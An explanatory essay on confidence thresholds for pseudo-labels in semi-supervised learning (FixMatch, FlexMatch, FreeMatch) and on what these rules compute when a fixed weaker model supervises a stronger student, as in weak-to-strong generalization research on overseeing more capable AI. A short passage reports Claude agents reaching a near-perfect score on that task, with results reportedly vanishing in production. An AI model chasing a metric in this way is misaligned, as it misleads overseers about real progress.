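# Why learner-status pseudo-label thresholds assume a teacher that improves with the student

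## Pseudo-labels, confidence thresholds and training on a weaker model's labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs such as images or sentences into classes. It normally learns from examples labeled with the right answer, which are expensive to produce when only a doctor or another expert can label them. Unlabeled examples cost very little. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a large set of unlabeled ones. One of its standard tools is the pseudo-label, a label that a model produces and that is then used as a training target.

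*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a pseudo-label as a vector of class probabilities that a model predicts for an input, as opposed to a label that came with the dataset. With three classes, it might be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), or it might be all-or-nothing, such as (0, 1, 0). The definition allows pseudo-labels to come from the model being trained or from a separate model, as in knowledge distillation, where one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. In either case, the model whose predictions serve as labels is the teacher.

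Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so many methods train only on those to which the teacher assigns a probability above a cutoff. Researchers developed these cutoffs, including those that change as the learner improves, for models that label their own data. In 2023, a group at OpenAI studied strong models trained on the labels of a weaker model that never changes. It is not obvious that the same cutoffs would work in this setting.

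### A model that labels its own data

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, set out a rule for image classification that is simple enough to serve as the model case. In their standard configuration each training step uses 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. On the labeled images the model trains in the ordinary way. For each unlabeled image it first receives a lightly altered copy, perhaps flipped left to right or shifted by up to an eighth of its width, and outputs a probability for every class. If the highest of these probabilities reaches 0.95, the class it belongs to becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing at this step. The model then has to predict the pseudo-label from a heavily altered copy of the same image, with distorted colours, a rotation or shear, and a patch missing. In symbols, the loss on the unlabeled images is

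$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b)\ge\tau\big)\; \mathrm{H}\big(\hat q_b,\; p_m(y\mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

μB is the number of unlabeled images in the batch, q_b is the model's prediction on the light copy of image u_b, and the pseudo-label q̂_b is the most probable class in q_b. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the highest probability in q_b reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction p_m on the heavy copy 𝒜(u_b) assigns less probability to the pseudo-label.

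A model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Sohn and colleagues trained on a pseudo-label only when the confidence reached a threshold, which was 0.95 on most of their benchmarks and 0.7 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. With a threshold of 0.95, a model that assigns a photograph a probability of 0.97 for "cat" trains on the label "cat". If it assigns 0.80 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", it skips the photograph and makes a new prediction the next time the photograph comes up.

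On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained on only 250 labeled images got 41.92% of the test images wrong. FixMatch used the same labels plus the unlabeled images and got 5.07% wrong. The confidence cutoff alone does not produce this improvement. When the pseudo-label came from a heavily altered copy of the image, training diverged early. When the model trained on a lightly altered copy instead of a heavily altered one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing.

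The cutoff also works as a schedule for the unlabeled part of the loss. Early in training, few images reach 0.95, and this part stays small because the formula divides by all 448 images, not just those that pass. As confidence rises, more images pass and their combined weight grows. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this gives the method a curriculum "for free".

Utilization is the share of unlabeled examples that pass the threshold. (Sohn and colleagues call it the mask rate and describe it as the number of examples they mask out, but their formula counts the ones that get through.) They measured it at the end of training, for a range of thresholds, on one CIFAR-10 split with 250 labels:

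| Threshold | Unlabeled images that pass | Wrong labels among those | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

With a single split, differences of a few tenths of a point in test error mean little, but the results still show that a higher threshold leaves fewer, cleaner labels. These figures are from the end of training, and a fixed threshold of 0.95 wastes the most unlabeled data at the start. In *FlexMatch*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected that a fixed threshold ignores a considerable amount of unlabeled data early in training and treats easy and hard classes alike. They proposed a learner-status threshold, a cutoff recomputed during training from the learner's own predictions. FreeMatch, a later method, uses the same idea.

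Confidence thresholds use a model's confidence as a stand-in for correctness. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 80 out of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The paper compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The FixMatch table shows some of the same overconfidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 1% of the predictions it makes at 0.99 or above, but the run with that threshold was wrong on 2.06%.

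Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues recommend, changes a network's confidence without changing its accuracy. It rescales all of the network's raw scores by one constant before they become probabilities, so the top class for every input stays the same. Such a rescaling could still reduce utilization at a threshold of 0.95 from nearly all examples to a small fraction. Good calibration on one dataset also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites findings that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data shift away from what the model was trained on.

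The characteristic failure of self-labeling is confirmation bias. A model mislabels an example, trains on the wrong label and becomes more confident in it, which makes the mistake harder to correct later. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) shows this on "two moons", a toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. With four labels per crescent, a naive self-labeling network separated the classes with a straight line and never adapted to the curves formed by the unlabeled points. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the naive method had an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which reduces the network's confidence, lowered the error to 7.16%. With only 500 labels, the error was 32.10% even with blending.

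Scarce labels and early mistakes make confirmation bias worse. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) studied this with FlexMatch, measuring confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training. Extra pseudo-labels from a separate clustering step helped more when they were added early, before the model had trained on many of its own errors. A high confidence threshold is one defence. Sohn and colleagues attribute the poorer results at low thresholds in their table to confirmation bias, although the best and worst results there differ by only about 1.5 points.

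### Labels from a fixed, weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) addressed a different worry, that humans may not be able to judge the outputs of models much more capable than themselves. Companies align today's AI models (roughly, make them do what people intend) largely by having humans rate their outputs. Nobody can yet test directly how well this would work with much more capable models, so the OpenAI team ran an analogous experiment with a small model in the human's place.

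For their language tasks, they turn 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions and split each dataset in half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The weak supervisor then predicts on the second half, and its predictions, usually class probabilities, are the weak labels. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on true labels to measure the ceiling, which is how well the strong model can do on the task with good supervision.

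The supervisor labels the data once, so the weak labels and their probabilities stay the same as the student learns. This is the main difference from FixMatch, where the current model produces new labels at every step.

Why would the student do any better than its supervisor? Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to draw out what is there. The opposing consideration is that the student's training objective rewards copying the supervisor, errors included, and with unlimited data a perfect copy is what one should expect. In practice the students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, by very different margins. To compare the margins across tasks the team defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

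$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's performance} - \text{weak supervisor's performance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's performance}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well with weak labels as with true ones. In one side experiment on ImageNet photographs, the weak supervisor, an old image network, was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 60.7% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 63.7% when trained on true labels. It therefore recovered 4.1 points of a 7.1-point gap, a PGR of about 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% with the weak labels, but its PGR was only 41.5% because it reached 74.9% with true labels. Since a better model can have a lower PGR, the measure should be reported with the underlying accuracies.

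Simple fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap on the language tasks, even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half with the largest students. It usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a human would prefer.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same set-up and measure, with a half-billion-parameter model supervising a four-billion-parameter one. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. A high score on one dataset may not carry over to other settings. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production.

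### Three roles, one model or two

A thresholded training scheme has to specify which model produces the labels, which model trains on them, and which model's confidence determines which examples pass. FixMatch uses the same model for all three, which is why the formula above contains only one set of predictions, p_m. FlexMatch does the same, but also uses the model's confidence to set the threshold.

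| Role | FixMatch | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the labels | The learner, anew at each step | The fixed supervisor, once |
| Learns | The learner | The strong student |
| Supplies the confidence for a cutoff | The learner | Either model, by choice |

The problem arises in the last row. For example, a model might have to mark a proposed answer to a science question as correct or incorrect. The fixed supervisor assigns a probability of 0.62 to "correct", but halfway through training, the strong student assigns 0.98 to "incorrect". In FixMatch, the label and the learner can't disagree like this at the moment of labeling, because the pseudo-label is the class to which the learner assigns the highest probability at that moment.

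A cutoff of 0.95 on the supervisor's confidence discards the example for the whole of training, because the supervisor's confidence in it stays at 0.62. How much this helps depends on how well the supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well-calibrated, but *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidence signals are often miscalibrated on complex tasks and can be high for answers that are fluent but wrong.

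A cutoff on the student's confidence lets the example through, but 0.98 is the student's confidence in the opposite answer, so it is no evidence for the label that the student is about to train on. One could swap in the student's own answer as the target. The student is then labeling its own data again, with the risk of confirmation bias that comes with it. (The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues goes part of the way, with a target that mixes the two.)

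When one model writes the labels, learns from them and sets the confidence cutoff, a rise in its confidence changes all three together, and if its accuracy has risen too, all three improve. Learner-status thresholds could rely on this link in the setting they were designed for. The question is how they behave when a fixed supervisor writes the labels and only the student improves.

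## What "learning status" means and the argument for tying a threshold to it

A method that adjusts a cutoff to the learner's progress needs a way to measure that progress, and accuracy is the obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues describe an ideal rule that multiplies a fixed cutoff by the learner's current accuracy on each class. With a fixed cutoff of 0.95, a class on which the learner is 60% accurate would get a cutoff of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. They rejected this rule because measuring accuracy requires labeled examples held back from training, which are scarce in semi-supervised learning, and because repeating the measurement at every step would slow training considerably.

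FlexMatch and FreeMatch estimate "learning status" from the learner's predictions on unlabeled images. Without correct labels, they measure the learner's confidence, so the argument for their thresholds depends on how well confidence can stand in for accuracy.

### FlexMatch counts confident predictions

FlexMatch keeps FixMatch's cutoff τ = 0.95, but uses it first for counting. For each class c at training step t, it counts the unlabeled images that the learner assigns to c with a confidence above τ:

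$$\sigma_t(c)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\max p_{m,t}(y\mid u_n)>\tau\big)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big(\arg\max p_{m,t}(y\mid u_n)=c\big)$$

N is the number of unlabeled images, and p_{m,t}(y|u_n) is the learner's prediction for image u_n. FlexMatch then divides each count by the largest one and scales the fixed cutoff by the result:

$$\beta_t(c)=\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_c\sigma_t},\qquad \mathcal{T}_t(c)=\beta_t(c)\cdot\tau$$

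The class with the most confident predictions keeps the cutoff of 0.95, and every other class gets a lower one. An image contributes to training if the learner's confidence exceeds the cutoff for the predicted class.

Zhang and colleagues made two changes to this basic rule. They noticed that early in training the model may assign most images to a single class, just because of its random starting weights, which makes the counts unreliable. They therefore put a larger number in the denominator while most images remain uncounted:

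$$\beta_t(c)=\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max\{\max_c\sigma_t,\;N-\sum_c\sigma_t\}}$$

Suppose 3,000 of 50,000 unlabeled images have passed 0.95, and 1,000 of them are in the leading class. The denominator is 47,000, so even the leading class has a ratio of only 0.02. All cutoffs are therefore close to zero, and nearly every image trains the learner. The cutoffs rise as more images pass. This warm-up improved accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point on CIFAR-100.

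FlexMatch also applies a curve, M(x) = x/(2−x), to the ratio before multiplying by τ. The curve keeps the cutoff low while a class is far behind and raises it steeply as the class catches up. A class with half as many confident predictions as the leader gets a cutoff of 0.32, compared with 0.475 without the curve. At a quarter of the leader's count, the cutoff is 0.14, which excludes almost nothing in a ten-class problem because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 0.1.

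FlexMatch stores the class of each image's latest confident prediction instead of rechecking every image at each step. If the learner's confident prediction for an image changes from cat to dog, the image moves from the cat count to the dog count, and the cutoff for "cat" can fall. If the learner only becomes less sure that the image shows a cat, the stored label doesn't change.

After the warm-up, the ratio compares a class with the leading class but doesn't measure how accurate the leading class's predictions are. If the learner had the same number of confident predictions in each of the ten classes, every cutoff would be 0.95, whether those predictions were mostly right or mostly wrong.

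### FreeMatch averages confidence

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, objected that FlexMatch still derives its cutoffs from a number that someone has to choose in advance. Their method starts from the learner's average confidence on unlabeled images:

$$\tau_0=\frac1C,\qquad \tau_t=\lambda\,\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,m_t$$

C is the number of classes, and m_t is the average of max(q_b) over the current batch of unlabeled images, with q_b as in the FixMatch formula. The constant λ is slightly below 1, which makes τ_t a running average. With λ = 0.999, τ_t mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, out of about a million. The exact value of λ seems to matter little. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, four settings from 0.9 to 0.9999 gave error rates between 4.90% and 5.03%.

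FreeMatch keeps a second running average for each class, of the probability that the learner gives to that class over all images, and uses it to adjust the overall cutoff:

$$\tilde p_t(c)=\lambda\,\tilde p_{t-1}(c)+(1-\lambda)\,\bar q_t(c),\qquad \tau_t(c)=\frac{\tilde p_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\tilde p_t(c')}\cdot\tau_t$$

Here q̄_t(c) is the average probability for class c in the current batch, and the running averages p̃_t(c) also start at 1/C. For example, a learner's average probability might be 0.12 for "ship", the highest of any class, and 0.09 for "cat". If the overall cutoff is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.80 for ships and 0.60 for cats.

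Apart from the class adjustment, an image passes when the learner is more confident about it than it has recently been on average. In a ten-class problem the cutoff starts at 0.1 and follows the average upward. (FreeMatch also has an extra loss that encourages varied predictions across classes, but this is separate from the threshold.)

Both methods set a low cutoff where the learner is weak, which lets in labels that are more likely to be wrong. A designer who cared only about clean labels would set a high cutoff there. Wang and colleagues accept the extra errors early because more data speeds up learning, and they rely on a higher cutoff later to limit confirmation bias. Zhang and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff for classes that are hard to learn.

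### The four premises

Whether this trade pays off depends on four premises, which neither paper lists in this form:

1. The learner writes its own labels.
2. Its confidence rises during training.
3. As its confidence rises, its labels become more accurate.
4. It keeps issuing new labels, so it can correct an early mistake.

If all four conditions hold, a low cutoff at the start does limited damage because the bad labels are temporary. The cutoff can rise later without discarding too many examples because the learner has become more confident, and raising it helps because the examples the learner is still unsure about are the most likely to have wrong labels.

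Premise 1 is implicit in the notation. In FreeMatch, the same prediction q_b supplies the pseudo-label, the confidence that has to exceed the cutoff, and one of the terms averaged into the cutoff. The papers did not need to state this as an assumption, since their setting has only one model. Later work uses the same language. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (2025), on medical images, criticizes thresholds that rise on a preset schedule because they don't reflect "the model's actual learning status". With two models, it would be unclear which one this phrase refers to.

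#### Why confidence rises

Wang and colleagues state premise 2 when setting up their theoretical example, where they expect a confidence parameter to grow during training. There is good reason to expect this because, as Lee (2013) pointed out in *Pseudo-Label*, training a model on its own most probable class is in effect entropy regularization. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, and it is zero when one class has all of it, so training a model to reduce entropy trains it to be more confident.

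FixMatch and its successors complicate this slightly by using a lightly augmented and a heavily augmented copy of each image. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) showed that when the learner predicts the same class for both copies, the loss is just the negative logarithm of the highest probability on the heavily augmented copy. Training can then reduce the loss only by raising that probability, whether or not the class is correct. In the three methods they tested (FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch), the learner predicted the same class for both copies of more than 80% of the admitted images after some training.

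This loss is also steep when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal. For two classes with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, its slope with respect to the larger probability is about −1.96, compared with about −0.04 for ordinary entropy. So the learner quickly becomes more confident in its guess, even if the guess is wrong.

Premise 2 is therefore probably the safest of the four, because the loss directly rewards confidence. But this raises a problem for premise 3, since some of the rise in confidence would happen even if the learner were learning nothing new.

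#### Whether accuracy rises with it

Two claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that, at any one moment, the learner's more confident predictions are more often right. Any confidence cutoff needs some version of this claim. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2018) state it outright in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training*. They adapted networks that had learned to label the pixels of computer-generated street scenes to real photographs, assuming that "target samples with larger prediction probability have better prediction accuracy".

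The other claim is that as the learner's confidence rises over time, so does its accuracy. A threshold that follows the learner's status needs this as well. Zhang and colleagues come close to stating it in what they call their key assumption, that with a high cutoff the number of confident predictions in a class reflects how well the learner has learned it. Wang and colleagues write that one can estimate learning from "the prediction confidence of a well-calibrated model". That estimate depends on the model being well-calibrated, and FreeMatch does nothing in particular to make it so.

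Others take the link between confidence and performance for granted. *SPARSE Data, Rich Results* (2025) sets its cutoff at a percentile of the model's confidence and describes the rule as "naturally accommodating the model's improving performance". But a percentile rises whenever confidence does, whether or not performance has improved.

There is evidence for the link. When Wang and colleagues trained FreeMatch on STL-10, a ten-class photograph benchmark, with 40 labels, the cutoff and accuracy both rose over the run. But they also found that FlexMatch gave the full 0.95 cutoff to two STL-10 classes that the learner was still confusing with others, despite making many confident predictions of them.

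Mishra and colleagues measured how far confidence and accuracy had come apart by the end of training. They used CIFAR-100 and a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image network that tends to be comparatively well calibrated. Their measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column below adds this gap to the accuracy, which gives the model's average confidence if the whole gap is overconfidence:

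| Labels | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | FixMatch | 68.72% | 27.77 points | about 96% |
| 200 | FlexMatch | 71.73% | 21.95 points | about 94% |
| 200 | FreeMatch | 76.08% | 18.27 points | about 94% |
| 400 | FixMatch | 80.58% | 13.45 points | about 94% |
| 400 | FlexMatch | 82.39% | 11.95 points | about 94% |
| 400 | FreeMatch | 83.82% | 11.56 points | about 95% |

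Accuracy varies by 15 points across the models, but the implied confidence barely varies. The table compares different models, not one model over time, so it can't show that the link fails within a run. It does suggest that a model can reach about 94% confidence almost regardless of how much it has learned. A FreeMatch cutoff near 0.94 would then be very weak evidence of whether the learner is right 76% or 84% of the time.

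The same team tried limiting the model's confidence by penalizing large gaps between its raw class scores. Calibration improved in nearly every comparison, and error fell in 16 of 18. Many of the error reductions are small relative to the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the models could be made much less confident without losing accuracy. On STL-10 with 40 labels, for example, FreeMatch's calibration error fell from 10.49 to 3.74 points and its test error from 14.88% to 13.18%.

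*CalibrateMix* (2025) also criticizes FixMatch and FlexMatch for having no explicit calibration mechanism. One possible fix is to check the threshold against true labels. *ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for outlining organs in abdominal scans, uses the labeled scans to guide how its thresholds change, and criticizes FreeMatch for relying mainly on unlabeled predictions. Wang and colleagues themselves note a potential limitation: their threshold still relies on heuristics about the model's predictions.

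#### Whether early mistakes get corrected

Premise 4 comes from the training loop. The learner makes a new prediction each time it sees an image, and FlexMatch overwrites the image's stored label when the new prediction is confident. Zou and colleagues instead work in rounds, labeling the most confident pixels, retraining the network and then labeling everything again.

But a new label only helps if it differs from the old one. The true labels and correctly labeled similar images can help correct a learner's mistake, but confirmation bias reinforces it. Mishra and colleagues describe early errors as "hardly recoverable". In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how training on pseudo-labels changed a network's prediction for a handwritten "4". Correct pseudo-labels raised the probability of the right answer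 over time, while wrong ones lowered it a little at each step, and these small effects added up to what the researchers call a "negative loop".

This problem seems to be more serious on some datasets than others. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FixMatch had an error of 11.76% with a fixed cutoff of 0.25 and 7.47% with a fixed cutoff of 0.95. FlexMatch beat both even though its cutoffs start below 0.25, so the learner must have recovered from most of its early errors on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues still found that keeping the cutoff at 0.5 or above helped slightly, possibly because it kept out some of the worst early labels.

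### An example in which confidence rises and accuracy doesn't

Wang and colleagues support their threshold with a small theoretical example. Each input is a single number x. Half the inputs belong to a negative class and half to a positive class, and x follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) within each class. The curves have means μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₂ the larger, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The classifier gives the positive class the probability

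$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(x-\tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2})\big)}$$

The number β (unrelated to FlexMatch's ratio β_t(c)) controls how quickly the probability moves toward 0 or 1 as x moves away from the midpoint. Wang and colleagues say β reflects the model's learning status and expect it to grow during training.

An input gets a positive pseudo-label when s(x) > τ. Solving for x, this happens when x lies more than log(τ/(1−τ))/β above the midpoint. Inputs equally far below the midpoint get a negative pseudo-label, and those in between get none. The theorem follows from adding up the areas under the two curves. For positive labels it gives

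$$P(Y_p=1)=\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\sigma_2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The left term counts correct positive labels and the right term counts wrong ones. The formula for negative labels swaps σ₁ and σ₂. When the two spreads differ, one class therefore gets more pseudo-labels than the other even though they are equally common, which is part of the case for a separate cutoff per class.

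Wang and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, but it is easy to do. Take means 2 apart, standard deviations of 1 and a fixed cutoff of 0.95. Since log(0.95/0.05) is about 2.94, utilization is Φ(1 − 2.94/β) + Φ(−1 − 2.94/β):

| β | Utilization | Accuracy among admitted examples | Accuracy on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 97.9% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 92.2% | 84.1% |

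With a fixed cutoff, the less confident learner uses almost no data and the more confident one accepts many more wrong pseudo-labels. This reproduces the pattern that worried Wang and colleagues, who conclude that the cutoff should rise with β.

The problem is in the last column, where accuracy stays at Φ(1) = 84.1% because the classifier always puts its boundary at the midpoint between the two classes, the best possible place for it. As β grows, the classifier gives the same answers with more confidence, so the parameter that is supposed to reflect learning status reflects only confidence.

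The classifier is calibrated only at β = 2. It is underconfident at lower values and overconfident at higher ones. With β = 5, examples that just reach a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only about 76% of the time. Premise 2 therefore holds in the example by construction. Premise 3 holds at a single moment, because inputs further from the midpoint are easier, but it fails as a claim about change over time, because confidence goes up and accuracy doesn't.

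In this example, the only reason to raise the cutoff is to cancel the inflation. Cutoffs of 0.813, 0.95 and 0.9994 for the three values of β would admit the same 32.5% of examples each time, with 97.9% accuracy. Raising the cutoff this way is sensible, but it corrects for a changing scale rather than responding to a better learner.

FreeMatch's own rule cancels only part of the inflation. In the example the two classes have equal average probabilities, so the class adjustment does nothing and the cutoff settles at the average confidence:

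| β | FreeMatch cutoff | Utilization | Accuracy among admitted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 51% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 0.841 | 60% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 0.933 | 75% | 91.5% |

In FreeMatch's favour, the swings are much smaller than with the fixed cutoff. But the share of wrong labels still doubles while the learner's answers stay the same.

Suppose instead that the learner does improve, by finding features that move the class means from 2 apart to 4 apart, while β stays at 2. Its accuracy on all examples rises to 97.7%. At a fixed cutoff of 0.95, about 70% of the examples pass, and more than 99.9% of those have the right label. The overconfident learner with β = 5 admitted almost the same share of examples, 71.6%, but only 92.2% of those had the right label. FlexMatch counts how many predictions pass a high cutoff, and that count would hardly distinguish the two learners.

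Premise 3 may still hold for real networks, which usually get more accurate as they train, but the example can't be evidence for it. Only experiments can show whether thresholds that follow confidence work because confidence and competence rise together.

### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues compared several thresholding rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, leaving out FreeMatch's extra loss so that only the threshold varied:

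| Threshold | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 (FixMatch) | 7.47% ± 0.28 |
| 0.95 scaled by class counts (FlexMatch) | 4.97% ± 0.06 |
| 0.95 scaled by FreeMatch's class adjustment | 5.13% ± 0.03 |
| FreeMatch's average confidence, same for all classes | 6.06% ± 0.65 |
| FreeMatch's average confidence scaled by FlexMatch's class counts | 8.40% ± 2.49 |
| Preset admission rate, by class | 16.65% ± 2.90 |
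| FreeMatch, complete threshold | 4.92% ± 0.04 |

Both learner-status thresholds clearly beat the fixed one, and the difference between FlexMatch and FreeMatch is too small to be meaningful. In the intermediate rows, keeping 0.95 and only adjusting it by class lowers the error to 5.13%, which is most of the total gain. A threshold that follows the learner's average confidence without any class adjustment reaches 6.06%, with much more variation between runs. On this benchmark, treating classes differently seems to matter more than raising the overall cutoff as the learner grows more confident, although the argument in the two-Gaussian example is mainly about the overall cutoff.

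The advantage also depends on labels being scarce. With 250 labels, the error rates on CIFAR-10 were 4.86% for FixMatch, 4.98% for FlexMatch and 4.88% for FreeMatch. The other benefit is faster training. With 40 labels, Zhang and colleagues report that FlexMatch reached 94.29% accuracy after 200,000 steps, compared with 56.35% for FixMatch.

The poor result for a preset admission rate is harder to interpret. The rule comes from Zou and colleagues, who admitted the most confident 20% of pixels within each class in the first round of labeling, added 5 percentage points per round and stopped at 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did badly because the admission rate should change during training, and they cite their theoretical example. But they write of that example that the cutoff should ideally rise with β "to maintain a stable sampling rate throughout". In the example, a constant rate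 cancels the inflation perfectly. For a real learner that improves, a rate held at 20% or even 50% would discard many good labels late in training, when FixMatch could use nearly every image. The result therefore makes more sense if the learner was becoming more accurate, which the example leaves out.

#### The exception of SVHN

On SVHN, a benchmark of photographed digits, FlexMatch did worse than FixMatch, the fixed-cutoff method it was meant to improve on. Its error was 8.19% against FixMatch's 3.81% with 40 labels, and 6.72% against 1.96% with 1,000 labels, so scarce labels can't be the explanation.

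Zhang and colleagues think the cause is that some digits are more common in SVHN than others. FlexMatch's count for a class depends on how many images the class has as well as on how well the learner recognizes it. If a digit has a third as many images as the most common one, its ratio stays at 1/3 even when the learner recognizes every image of both digits with high confidence. The curve turns this ratio into 0.2, which sets the cutoff at 0.19 for the rest of training, so noisy labels keep coming in long after the learner has learned the class.

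FreeMatch's class adjustment has the same weakness, because a rare class also has a low average probability. Cheng and colleagues note that both methods implicitly assume balanced classes. Both can still have lower error than FixMatch when classes are imbalanced. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 150 times as many images as its smallest, FreeMatch had an error of 28.8%, FlexMatch 29.5% and FixMatch 31.2%.

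On SVHN, Wang and colleagues also found that a low cutoff early in training hindered learning. So for this dataset they first trained the model on labeled images alone for two passes, or 2,048 steps, and kept the cutoff between 0.9 and 0.95 throughout. With these changes, FreeMatch reached an error rate of 1.97% with 40 labels.

This is the best result in their comparison, but it is weak evidence for a threshold that follows the learner. A threshold that can move by only 0.05 is nearly fixed, and FixMatch did just as well with 1,000 labels. The supervised warm-up may explain much of the improvement with 40 labels. Dash, an earlier method whose threshold changes by a preset rule, had the same warm-up in these experiments and reached 2.19%.

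## What the adaptive rules compute when the teacher never changes

Zhang and colleagues tested FlexMatch, and Wang and colleagues tested FreeMatch, on learners that label their own images. The equations in both methods take a list of confidences and return a cutoff, so they can also be applied to the confidences of a fixed supervisor. The derivations below do this with invented supervisors. Their results follow from the published formulas and aren't experimental findings.

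Suppose the supervisor has labeled N examples, giving example n the label ŷ_n with confidence c_n, and both stay fixed. At each step, the student trains on the labels in the batch whose confidence exceeds the current cutoff for their class. FreeMatch or FlexMatch computes that cutoff from the supervisor's confidences exactly as it would from a learner's.

### FreeMatch's cutoff rises because it is a running average

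FreeMatch's overall cutoff is a running average of the mean confidence in each batch. With a fixed supervisor, the batch mean depends only on which examples the batch happens to contain, so it stays close to the supervisor's overall mean confidence, m. Treating the two as equal, the cutoff is λτ₀ + (1−λ)m after one step and λ²τ₀ + (1−λ²)m after two. After t steps it is

$$\tau_t=\lambda^t\,\tau_0+(1-\lambda^t)\,m$$

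(Ignoring the batch noise is harmless. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a batch has 32 examples, the cutoff wobbles by less than 0.001.)

This formula doesn't depend on the student. The cutoff starts at τ₀ = 1/C, which is 0.5 for yes-or-no questions, and approaches m at a speed that depends only on λ. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.999 in all their experiments. If m is 0.8, the cutoff is about 0.69 after 1,000 steps and 0.80 after 5,000.

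To see what this does to the training data, take the two-Gaussian classifier from the earlier example as the supervisor, with means 2 apart, standard deviations of 1 and β = 1.5. Its mean confidence is then almost exactly 0.80, and 84.1% of its labels are right:

| Step | FreeMatch cutoff | Labels that pass | Right labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 84.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 74% | 91.6% |
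| 2,000 | 0.76 | 63% | 93.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.80 | 56% | 95.1% |

The cutoff in the table rises and the labels that pass become more accurate, although the teacher hasn't changed. These numbers would be the same if the student had learned nothing or its training had diverged, so someone watching them during training might wrongly think that the method was working as intended.

The column of passing labels differs from self-labeling because the teacher's confidences are frozen, so a rising cutoff can only exclude examples. In self-labeling, the learner's confidence rises along with the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues reported a stably high admission rate on STL-10. The rule's designers wanted it to keep utilization steady, but with a frozen teacher it removes almost half the data.

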